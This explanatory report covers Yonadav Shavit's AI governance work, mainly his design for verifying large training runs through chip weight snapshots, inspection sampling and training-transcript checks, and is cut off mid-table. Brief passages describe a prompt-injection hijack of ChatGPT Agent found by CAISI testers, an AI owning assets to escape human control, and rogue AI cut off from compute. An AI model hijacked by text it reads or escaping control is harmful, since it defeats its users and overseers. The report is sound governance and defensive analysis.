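# Yonadav Shavit on verifying compute use and governing AI agents

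## Who is Yonadav Shavit, and what has he argued about AI policy?

Yonadav Shavit, who usually goes by Yo, is a computer scientist who moved into AI policy. He mainly studies how a government could check whether the organisations that train large AI systems keep to agreed rules. "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?", which he published in 2023, describes a design for such checks. Later that year he was a lead author of an OpenAI white paper on AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision.

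In 2023, Shavit was finishing a PhD in computer science at Harvard. Upcarta's copy of his X profile from that year lists his past affiliations as MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the freelancing marketplace Upwork, and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. In a biography, MATS's *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*, he describes his thesis as a study of mechanisms for verifying claims about large-scale AI training that bear on national security. (MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers.) He joined OpenAI in 2023 as a technical policy researcher and later moved to its national security policy team, where his title was "Member of the Policy Staff, National Security Policy". Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s o3 Sparks AGI Debate*, an article about his posts on OpenAI's o3 model, instead calls him "Frontier AI Safety Policy Lead". According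 to secondhand accounts, he moved in May 2026 to the AI resilience programme of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, but his exact role there is unconfirmed.

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers. The total number of arithmetic steps this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute. Developers train models on ML chips, specialised data-centre processors such as NVIDIA's H100, which can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of that rate for a month perform about 10^24 FLOP. Training a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, takes far more chips than that. People who want to regulate AI pay so much attention to chips because they are physical objects that somebody makes, sells and houses.

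### Scoring rules that people can game

Shavit's early research had a different subject. In "Causal Strategic Linear Regression" (2020), he, Benjamin Edelman and Brian Axelrod studied what happens when an institution, such as a lender or a school, scores people by a formula they know. Borrowers and students then change whatever the formula rewards. Earlier work mostly treated such changes as deception that made applicants look better without improving them. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod allowed for some changes to improve the outcome, and for the institution not to know in advance which ones.

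The difficulty appears in a hypothetical university that scores applicants on subject knowledge and on certificates from short courses, but cares about their first-year marks. Each point of knowledge adds 2 to the first-year mark. Effort e on either item places a burden of e²/2 on the applicant, so each additional unit of effort is harder than the last. A unit of effort adds 1 point of knowledge or 3 certificate points.

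If the formula gives certificates a weight w, each unit of effort spent on them adds 3w to an applicant's score. The applicant's best choice is e = 3w, where the extra gain equals the extra burden, so certificate points rise by 9w. Similarly, a weight of v on knowledge raises knowledge by v. The table shows how four formulas affect the average applicant, first if certificates teach nothing and then if each certificate point adds 0.5 to the mark.

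| Weights (knowledge, certificates) | Rise in score | Rise in mark if certificates teach nothing | Rise in mark if a certificate point adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 0.5 | 6.25 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 2, 1 | 13 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 1, 2 | 37 | 2 | 11 |

If certificates teach nothing, the third formula raises scores by 13 points and marks by 4, and the other 9 points are gaming. The university might easily have arrived at that formula from honest statistics, since diligent students tend to collect certificates and get good marks.

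The last column is more surprising. A university that wants accurate predictions should use the true effects, 2 and 0.5, as weights, because the score then values each item at what it adds to the mark. The first formula also keeps the two rises equal, but it underrates applicants who already hold certificates. A university that wants its students to learn more would prefer the fourth formula to the third, although both have the same total weight (the squares add up to 5). Certificates add less to the mark per point, but applicants can acquire them so easily that rewarding them increases learning more. The formula that improves people most predicts very badly, with an error of 26 points.

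So improving outcomes, predicting them and learning what causes them are separate aims, and Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod gave an algorithm for each. All three algorithms depend on trying several formulas and observing how applicants respond. If the university switches from the first formula to the third, certificate points rise by 9 per applicant. If marks don't change, the certificates teach nothing, and if marks rise by 4.5, each certificate point raises marks by 0.5. Changing the formula is in effect an experiment, which is how the three get around a result by John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, also from 2020, that designing a rule which encourages real improvement is at least as hard as working out cause and effect from data.

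The results rely on the simplifying assumptions that effects are linear, applicants know the rule and respond to it optimally, and each new group resembles the last. The experiments also require judging some applicants by a bad formula so that the institution can learn that it is bad.

### The case for regulating frontier models

In July 2023 Shavit was listed as one of 24 authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper led by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and others. A note in the paper says that authorship does not imply that the individuals or their employers endorse every claim. Contributions ranged from writing to giving detailed feedback or attending a workshop on the draft. The paper is therefore evidence of the policy discussion Shavit took part in, but only weak evidence of his views on any particular claim.

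Anderljung and colleagues focused on highly capable models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They saw three reasons why ordinary product regulation would struggle. Dangerous capabilities can turn up unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Capabilities also spread, since someone may publish the weights, steal them or train a similar model, and a recall is then impossible.

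They propose that experts from government, industry, academia and civil society first set standards for what a careful developer ought to do. Regulators would also need to know what developers are doing, through registration, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers. Finally, they want a way to make developers comply, with options ranging from voluntary certification, to a supervisory authority that can impose fines, to a licence that a company must hold before it deploys a frontier model or even before it trains one.

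Under the proposed safety standards, a developer would assess a model's risks before release, including by testing for dangerous capabilities and controllability, and outside experts would also examine the model. The results would determine whether and how the developer deploys it, which might mean a restricted release or none. After deployment, the developer would keep monitoring the model and repeat the assessment when new information about its abilities emerges.

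Licensing drew the most criticism. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, replied the same month in "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment". He argued that nobody can certify that a general-purpose model will never serve a bad purpose, just as nobody can certify this of a computer or a pen. In his view, a rule that demands such certainty limits full access to a few companies and governments, which then become dangerously powerful. Howard wanted the law to regulate how people use AI and to leave its development unregulated.

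Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledged that regulation could entrench large companies, that industry might capture the regulator, and that a badly drawn definition of "frontier" could burden harmless work. They regarded licensing before training as a heavier step than licensing before deployment, and listed uncertainties on which they disagreed among themselves. But they did not share Howard's confidence in rules about use. If a model can do catastrophic harm and its weights are already on the internet, a law against misuse applies only after the fact, and the person responsible may be beyond the reach of any court. The dispute depends a good deal on how dangerous models become, which neither side could establish in 2023.

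Shavit's position at the time was milder than a blanket call for licences. On 14 April 2023, in a post that Upcarta reproduces, he praised "common-sense steps" for reducing harm from AI. He thought they would preserve the American lead by limiting the regulatory burden, especially if they targeted frontier systems. On 12 May he wrote that open-source language models were "awesome and should be supported". He added that some future tiers of model would threaten national security if developers released them openly and others fine-tuned them (trained them further for new purposes). He doubted that even GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had reached that level.

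### The Preparedness Framework

At OpenAI, Shavit worked on the company's own version of such rules. According to his MATS biography, he helped write the updated Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025. The biography doesn't identify which parts he worked on, and the framework is company policy, so it shouldn't be read as a statement of his personal opinions.

OpenAI uses the framework to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during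 development. OpenAI's staff test the model and write up its capabilities and safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, who decide.

OpenAI chose the tracked areas by asking whether a risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which had been in the first version of December 2023, and said it would deal with it through other policies.

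The most contested clause lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. There is a reasonable case for this, since one company's restraint achieves little if the same capability is available elsewhere. But the clause also makes the promise weakest during a race between developers, when people would most want to rely on it, and OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold.

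Frameworks of this kind had become normal by then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the underlying idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These policies are fairly similar to the safety standards in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but as company policies they lack the outside enforcement that Anderljung and colleagues thought would be necessary.

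Some outside scrutiny came from government institutes. Shavit led OpenAI's engagement with two of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to the same biography. OpenAI described some results in September 2025, in "Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems". CAISI's testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with a trick that hijacks the agent through text it reads, they could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen reports.

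Outsiders found these flaws and OpenAI fixed them, which is better evidence than a statement of principles. But OpenAI gave them access voluntarily and published the account itself.

In August 2026 the Israeli news site Walla, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which had worked on the framework, in a reorganisation (Walla's *OpenAI פירקה צוות שעסק בסיכוני AI קטסטרופליים* (2026)). The team had examined extreme scenarios and severe risks from the company's models. OpenAI can keep the framework without the team, but the framework relies heavily on internal judgement, so it also depends on who remains to make those judgements.

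### Preparing for superintelligence

Few of Shavit's public statements outside his papers are easy to trace. The most substantial is a thread he posted on X in December 2024, after OpenAI announced o3, a model whose test results convinced many people that human-level AI was close. He presented the thread as his own view and not his employer's.

He began by predicting that everyone will probably get access to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought the computing power it needs was modest compared with the number of chips the world would be making by the late 2020s. One company or country might own the best system, but he thought no state could base its security on permanently denying the technology to others. He also expected the corporate tax rate to become very important, because if AI agents do most of the work, governments will have to raise their money from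 the companies that own them. He argued that AI systems should not own assets, since an AI with its own capital could escape human control legally.

His fourth point was that you cannot imprison an AI that breaks the law, so cutting off its computing power may be the only way to stop it, according to Marketing AI Institute's summary. Laws about who may run what on which chips would then serve some of the purposes that criminal law serves for people. His last point was that technical alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, matters most, because more and more activity will take place without a human watching.

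The first point is in some tension with the fourth, because if powerful AI spreads everywhere, so do the chips that run it, and cutting off a rogue system gets harder. The first point is also in tension with his research on verification, which assumes that a government can keep track of large collections of chips. The positions are consistent if controlling compute is meant to enforce particular rules or gain time, rather than to keep the technology from rivals forever. Someone who expects training to become cheap quickly will still find the fourth point optimistic.

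If denial fails, a society has to be able to absorb attacks. The defences recommended in the thread include using AI to patch software and monitoring wastewater for engineered diseases. The OpenAI Foundation has taken up the same broad idea and lists AI resilience as one of its three initial priorities. It describes this work as support for practical technical solutions that maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in a note on its plans that OpenAI's recapitalisation in autumn 2025 had opened the way to significant resources.

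Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the public case for the programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he calls resilience "the work of our generation". The journalist Alex Heath reported that Zaremba was using a memoir of the campaign against smallpox as a guidebook. Heath's newsletter piece *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (2026) puts the commitment at $25 billion, but the $25 billion that OpenAI announced in October 2025 covered health research as well as resilience.

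## How would compute monitoring catch a forbidden training run?

Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in 2022. Training it took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6,667 days on a single H100 running at its peak rate. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (March 2023), Shavit asked how a government could tell that someone had carried out a training run of that size or larger in breach of agreed rules. He outlined a system for doing so but left several technical problems for others to solve.

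### Cheating only when it won't show

In Shavit's framework, a Verifier (a government or international body) checks on a Prover (a company or state that trains models). He assumes the Prover is willing to break a rule only if it can still look compliant afterwards. The Verifier therefore just has to make discovery likely enough to deter cheating, and it can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would.

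A state that no longer cares how it looks can leave the agreement. Shavit accepts this, since arms control also depends on continuing consent. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random because it wanted the same certainty about American missiles.

The rules could concern the total compute used in training, the training data (whether it includes code for attacking computers, for example), the training methods, the finished model's performance on agreed tests, or a combination of these. One of Shavit's examples caps the test scores of any model that has had more than a certain amount of training in writing code by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. A rule might ban a run it covers, require the developer to report it or get approval first, or require safety measures. He conceded that nobody could yet reliably predict a model's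 abilities from its compute, so choosing the thresholds was still an open problem.

Shavit cites nuclear inspection as a precedent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or, if run longer in a different arrangement, for a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with nuclear power don't use it to build weapons. Shavit credits this system with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 benefit from nuclear power.

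Chips pose a similar difficulty, because a helpful model and a dangerous one need the same hardware and differ only in code and data. A government that can't tell them apart may block both. Shavit thought verification might allow the United States to relax the export controls of October 2022, which denied China advanced chips. Unlike enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure, a chip keeps no trace of earlier work once new data have overwritten its memory, so the design has to create evidence for inspectors to examine.

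### Making the chips keep a record

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights among many chips, and each chip holds an up-to-date share throughout training. Shavit wants each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, to interrupt the work at random moments and save a copy of that share, called a weight snapshot, to the Prover's own storage.

The firmware also computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the snapshot. It either stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to or sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The Verifier sees the hash but not the weights. The Prover can't later pass off other weights as the snapshot, because they would have a different hash. The firmware has to take snapshots at random times because a Prover who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand.

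In Shavit's calculations, each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average. More frequent snapshots would catch more forbidden training, but each one briefly stops a chip and possibly the whole run, since the chips work in step. The chip must also reject any firmware that its maker hasn't signed, and any older version without the logging. NVIDIA had used a similar lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Different training programs keep the weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware might save the program along with the snapshot so that the weights can be located later.

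A snapshot shows only that a chip held certain numbers at a certain time. To show where those numbers came from, the Prover must keep a training transcript with the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the weights from intermediate stages. For each hash on a chip, the Prover must supply the transcript of the run that produced it. The Verifier confirms that the transcript is genuine by repeating parts of the training on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, then checks whether the training followed the rules.

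Provers must keep transcripts of small runs too, because one chip's share of the weights doesn't reveal the size of the whole run. Each intermediate copy of a large model may take up terabytes, and the Prover has to store them all until the inspection. Shavit thought Provers would accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent one.

### Following chips from the factory

None of this works if the Prover owns chips that the Verifier doesn't know about. Shavit therefore proposes that an international group of governments track ML chips from the factory onwards. Tracking is easier because few factories can make these chips. By his count, fewer than two dozen had suitable technology in 2023. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. A new factory would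 be hard to hide, because it needs lithography machines to print the circuits, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced kind.

Monitors would count the silicon wafers at the factory, perhaps with continuous video of key machines, and track the wafers to the plants that cut and package them. Those plants are more scattered than the factories, so the most recent holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. When a chip reached its buyer, the monitors would enter its serial number and owner in a chip-owner directory. Owners would report resales and breakages. If an owner claimed to have lost many chips, the monitors could investigate.

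### Why inspectors still need to see the chips

In principle the chips could report their hashes over a network, and Shavit thought this might deter most Provers. A determined state is harder to deter because it has unlimited physical access to its own chips, and hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with such access can defeat the features that verify a chip's firmware. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later examination, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

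Inspectors need to examine only a sample of chips, because a large run uses many of them and one incriminating chip is enough. The Verifier picks chips at random from the directory, then either sends inspectors to the data centre or has the Prover ship the chips to a neutral site with the storage drives removed. The inspectors check each chip's serial number, which also shows that the Prover hasn't secretly sold it. They then read the hashes in its log and look for signs of tampering, which would be evidence against a Prover who had disabled the logging.

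### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips that the Verifier must draw:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

The table explains the symbols, with values for a Prover who owns 100,000 H100s and trains a model of Chinchilla's size.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be found |
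| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Training compute above which the rule applies | 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP |
| a | FLOP that one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |
| C | Chips that the Prover owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| e | Base of natural logarithms | About 2.718 |

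One chip performs a × T FLOP during the run, so the run needs at least H ÷ (a × T) chips. In the example, a run that uses 6,667 H100-days over 30 days needs about 222 chips, or 0.22 percent of the stock. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.22 percent chance of having taken part.

The chip must also hold a snapshot. Chips save snapshots at random times, so the chance that a chip saves none in 30 days is e^(−3), or 5 percent, and 95 percent of the chips in the run will hold at least one. Multiplying 0.22 percent by 95 percent gives a 0.21 percent chance that any one inspection exposes the run.

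Each inspection therefore misses with a probability of 0.9979, and s inspections all miss with a probability of 0.9979 to the power s. The Verifier wants that to be no more than 10 percent. Taking logarithms gives about 1,090 inspections every 30 days, or 13,300 a year. The last factor, Tₘ ÷ T, allows for runs that span several monitoring periods, since the Verifier then gets several rounds of inspections and each can be smaller. (Shavit's appendix prints the final inequality the wrong way round, as an upper limit on s.)

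The 90 percent chance of detection applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't prove a violation, since the Prover might have been about to stop, so the Verifier needs one from the next H FLOP. The 222 chips in the example carry out this second H FLOP. To be equally sure of catching a run of exactly Chinchilla's size, the Verifier must halve H, which roughly doubles the inspections. Shavit wasn't very worried about smaller violations, because a model's performance improves slowly as its developer adds compute.

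The figures in his published table match a linear approximation of the formula. If x is the chance that any one inspection exposes the run, the approximation replaces the natural logarithm of 1 − x with −x. This is accurate when x is tiny, but not for small stocks of chips, where x is large. For a Prover with 1,000 chips, the table lists 132 inspections a year for Chinchilla, while the exact formula gives 118. For PaLM, a larger Google model, it lists 29 instead of about 10. It also lists 7 for a run of about 10^25 FLOP, although 1,000 H100s couldn't finish that run in 30 days.

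A Prover might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Each chip is then less likely to be sampled, but the run lasts through more rounds of inspections, and these effects almost cancel. Shavit found that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. For instance, if the run would normally occupy a fifth of the Prover's chips, making it take a hundred times as long lowers the chance from 90 to about 87 percent.

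A developer who uses more chips for a shorter time, hoping that most of them never save a snapshot, is more likely to be caught. Finishing the Chinchilla run in 3 days takes 2,222 chips. About 26 percent of them, or 576, will hold a snapshot that inspectors could find, compared with 211 chips if the run takes 30 days.

### Inspecting the whole world

A government could make several companies lend a few chips each to a secret run, so that no company's share stands out. Shavit's remedy is to sample the world's chips as though a single Prover owned them all. He estimated that finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that means 232 inspectors, and the IAEA had 280 in 2021. But finding a run the size of Chinchilla's among 10 million H100s would take 1.33 million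 inspections a year, so a few hundred inspectors would probably miss it.

Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million ML chips shipped by late 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. That implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip is about as powerful as an H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times as much as the run in Shavit's 2023 estimate.

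All rows of the table below except the first are this report's own calculations, not Shavit's or Epoch AI's. They use Equation 1 with Shavit's other assumptions: 30-day runs, a 90 percent chance of detection and 1,000 chips per inspector. The rows with 52 million H100-equivalents assume the stock grew 2.6-fold after the end of 2025.

| Threshold H (FLOP) | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
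|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, Shavit's estimate | 30 million | 232,000 | 232 |
| 10^25 | 20 million | 153,000 | 153 |
| 10^25 | 52 million | 397,000 | 397 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 20 million | 3,000 | 3 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 52 million | 7,900 | 8 |

How hard a limit on training runs is to enforce depends on the share of the world's computing capacity that a forbidden run takes up. A fixed threshold gets harder to enforce as capacity grows, while one that rises with the largest runs can remain easy to enforce. A shortage of inspectors is unlikely to defeat a rule about the very largest runs, although nobody would send only three people to inspect the world's data centres in practice. Even halving H to catch a run of exactly Grok 4's size only raises the number of inspectors from three to six.

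The estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that H100-equivalents compare chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, whereas Shavit used the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. A Prover who trains with 8-bit numbers needs about half as many chips, so catching the run takes about twice as many inspections. The estimates also assume that every chip runs at full speed. Real runs are less efficient and need more chips, which reduces the number of inspections needed.

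Checking one company takes much less work, provided nobody else lends it chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. On the same assumptions, a fleet of that size would need about 250 inspections a year if the threshold were 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

All these figures assume the directory is complete. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. A training run as large as Grok 4's needs about 193,000 H100s for 30 days at full speed. An organisation that controlled a third of the smuggled chips could train a model of that size, and sampling from the directory would not find it. As a backup, Shavit suggests inspecting data centres that governments discover by other means.

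### What the system would miss

Older chips leave a similar gap. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of ML chips, many without the necessary security features, and Shavit warned that governments might be unable to modify or even locate them. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones got faster, but that takes years. For leading chips from NVIDIA's V100 onwards, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. In the meantime, the unmonitored chips limit how small a run the Verifier can reliably detect.

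The system deliberately excludes small-scale training. A few consumer graphics cards can be enough to train a harmful model, such as a vision system for a terrorist's drone, but Shavit considered it unacceptable to police people's own computers. Large runs on such cards are harder because an RTX 4090 exchanges data with other chips at 64 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for an H100. He acknowledged research suggesting that such runs might still be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. He also acknowledged intense disagreement about whether the most capable models would keep needing large-scale training.

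Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights without being detected and run them on consumer graphics cards, so inspectors who prove the violation a few weeks after training ends may be too late to contain the model. The Verifier can try to catch the run earlier by setting a lower threshold and inspecting chips continually, but that takes more inspections.

The most awkward limit is probably that ML chips also do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing an exempt job. He also wanted to spare teaching and small research projects the burden of compliance. Some chips would therefore have to run without logging, and the Verifier could vouch only for those that the Prover allowed it to monitor. Even a small exemption is risky, because by the same arithmetic as before, 1 percent of the world's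 chips at the end of 2025 could have carried out a run as large as Grok 4's in about a month. Shavit proposed that Verifiers use their leverage to bring more of the chips under monitoring over time.

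## Can training records be checked, and does the compute proposal still hold up?

A weight snapshot is useful to inspectors only if they can find out how the Prover arrived at those weights. They can't rely on the training transcript the Prover hands over, because a Prover that broke the rules will falsify it. In 2023 Shavit described what a reliable test of transcripts would have to achieve, but he didn't have such a test.

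### Making a false record too expensive

Repeating the entire run would take as much compute as the original training. Even then the weights wouldn't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences that grow as training goes on. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, a check that takes less compute, for disputes over who owns a model. The owner keeps the training data in the order it was used, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The Verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the reported weights.

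The number of segments the Verifier has to repeat depends on how much of the record is false. If a tenth of the segments are false and repeating a false one always exposes it, repeating 22 random segments gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, since 0.9 to the power 22 is about 0.1. If only one in a hundred is false, the Verifier has to repeat about 230 for the same chance.

Researchers have since defeated Proof-of-Learning schemes, and Shavit's problem is harder. Proof-of-Learning guards against a thief who has the finished weights but not the training record, and who won't spend more than the original training cost. In Shavit's problem, the cheater trained the model, knows the true record, and may spend more than the original cost to produce a false one. A state that badly wants a forbidden model might pay twice the training cost to get both the model and a false record that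 hides it.

He called the stricter requirement Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A protocol consists of rules that the Prover follows while training and reporting, and a test that the Verifier applies afterwards. The test must accept a true transcript with high probability. It is J-efficient if it takes at most J computing time, and F-hard if nobody who spends less than F can reliably get it to accept a transcript whose data or settings differ substantially from the true ones. Ideally J is tiny and F is far above the cost of the original run.

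Shavit suggested several ways to raise F. One is to require every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that the Prover can't present the second half of a long run as a fresh start. The Prover could also commit to its data and settings by having the chip log a hash of them before training begins. Because the Prover doesn't yet know which weights a random snapshot will capture, it can't devise false data that lead to them. The Verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

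The isolated cluster that both sides trust would keep the Prover's secrets from the Verifier. The Prover first reports only hashes of its transcript. Later it loads the real data and weights into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports to the Verifier whether the transcript passed.

### What a model remembers of its training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, studied a slightly easier problem, in which the Verifier checks the data but not every setting. They found that just after a language model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage better than comparable text it hasn't trained on, and that this advantage then fades. Checking for this effect takes much less compute than repeating a segment of training.

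Memorisation of a passage is the model's average loss on unseen text minus its loss on the passage, where loss is a score that rises as predictions get worse. If a model's loss is 3.2 on unseen text and 3.1 on a passage, memorisation is 0.1. In a true record, memorisation of each batch of data jumps at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, a jump that invented checkpoints lack.

They also found a way to fix the order of the data in advance. The Prover hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes all the results together with a 32-bit number it chooses. The final hash determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one item changes the whole order, so a Prover can't finish training and then search for a more innocent-looking dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

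Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (weights). They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens, or word fragments, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps over 18,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The effect became clearer as the models got larger. Checking 1 percent of the data in each segment takes about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting the compute needed to repeat any suspicious segments.

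The memorisation test exposed invented checkpoints and flagged segments where the Prover had skipped as little as 5 percent of the declared data. It could not detect extra training data, because the Verifier can't test for passages it has never seen. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues enlarged a single segment by 50 percent with more web text, or by 5 percent with computer code. The weights changed by a suspicious amount between checkpoints, and repeating the segment's training confirmed the cheating.

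The tests would still miss a modest addition to a few segments or small direct edits to the weights, so they can't rule out a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) or training on a few copyrighted books. This gap matters much less for a limit on total compute, because breaking such a limit by a wide margin takes a lot of undeclared training. Choi and colleagues called their tests "an opening proposal", gave no proof of security, and assumed the Verifier would keep the Prover's secrets.

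### Stronger checks and their price

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses the problem of extra data by recording every update to the weights. Its software reduces the weights to a small fingerprint, hashes it and adds it to a signed chain of records. It also repeats a random 1 percent of the updates while training continues, which gives the Verifier about a 90 percent chance of catching a Prover who inserts 230 false updates. A change to just a few weights will almost certainly alter the fingerprint, and a change to many weights is easier to catch by repeating the update.

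Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The largest took up to 19 percent longer to train with their method. In a direct comparison, their method reliably caught added data and the one by Choi and colleagues did not. But the practical version depends on an obfuscated program that signs the records, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge or alter it. That may be reasonable for academic competitions, the use they had in mind, but it is a strong assumption when the trainer is a state.

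In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the random differences between repeated runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the result. Their software enforces one order on every type of hardware. Anyone can repeat any training step of their 1.6-billion-parameter model, even on a consumer graphics card, and get exactly the same bits. This made training about five times as expensive. They also published all the data, which a company with trade secrets wouldn't do.

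Zero-knowledge proofs could protect those secrets without a trusted cluster. Such a proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers that went into it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from those that take less computation and certify some property of the training or its result. Proving every step is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes per step for a small image-recognition network. At that pace, proving 18,000 steps would take about half a year.

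In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic about large models, but they observe that enforcement of today's compute rules depends on self-reporting. The methods of Liu and Sharma and of Donaghy and colleagues work on models of up to about 2 billion parameters. Nobody has yet tried them on a frontier training run or against a government that wants to cheat.

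### What later designs kept

Shavit's influence is easiest to trace in work on international agreements. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart, writing at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cite him for logging weights on chips. They rate the feasibility of this as medium and estimate that it is one to five years away. They also include Proof-of-Training-Transcript, and list repeating segments of training and testing for memorisation as ways to carry it out.

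*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Ben Harack and colleagues, 2025) propose many of the same measures as Shavit, but that alone doesn't show that they took them from him. Three of the Baker report's five authors had commented on his 2023 paper, which itself drew on Mauricio Baker's study of nuclear arms control. Shavit described "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", the 2024 overview by Girish Sastry and others, as concurrent work, so it is better seen as a companion to his paper than a successor.

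*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories. The table uses its findings for the three 2025 reports and adds Shavit's design for comparison.

| Measure | Shavit | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verification features on the chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
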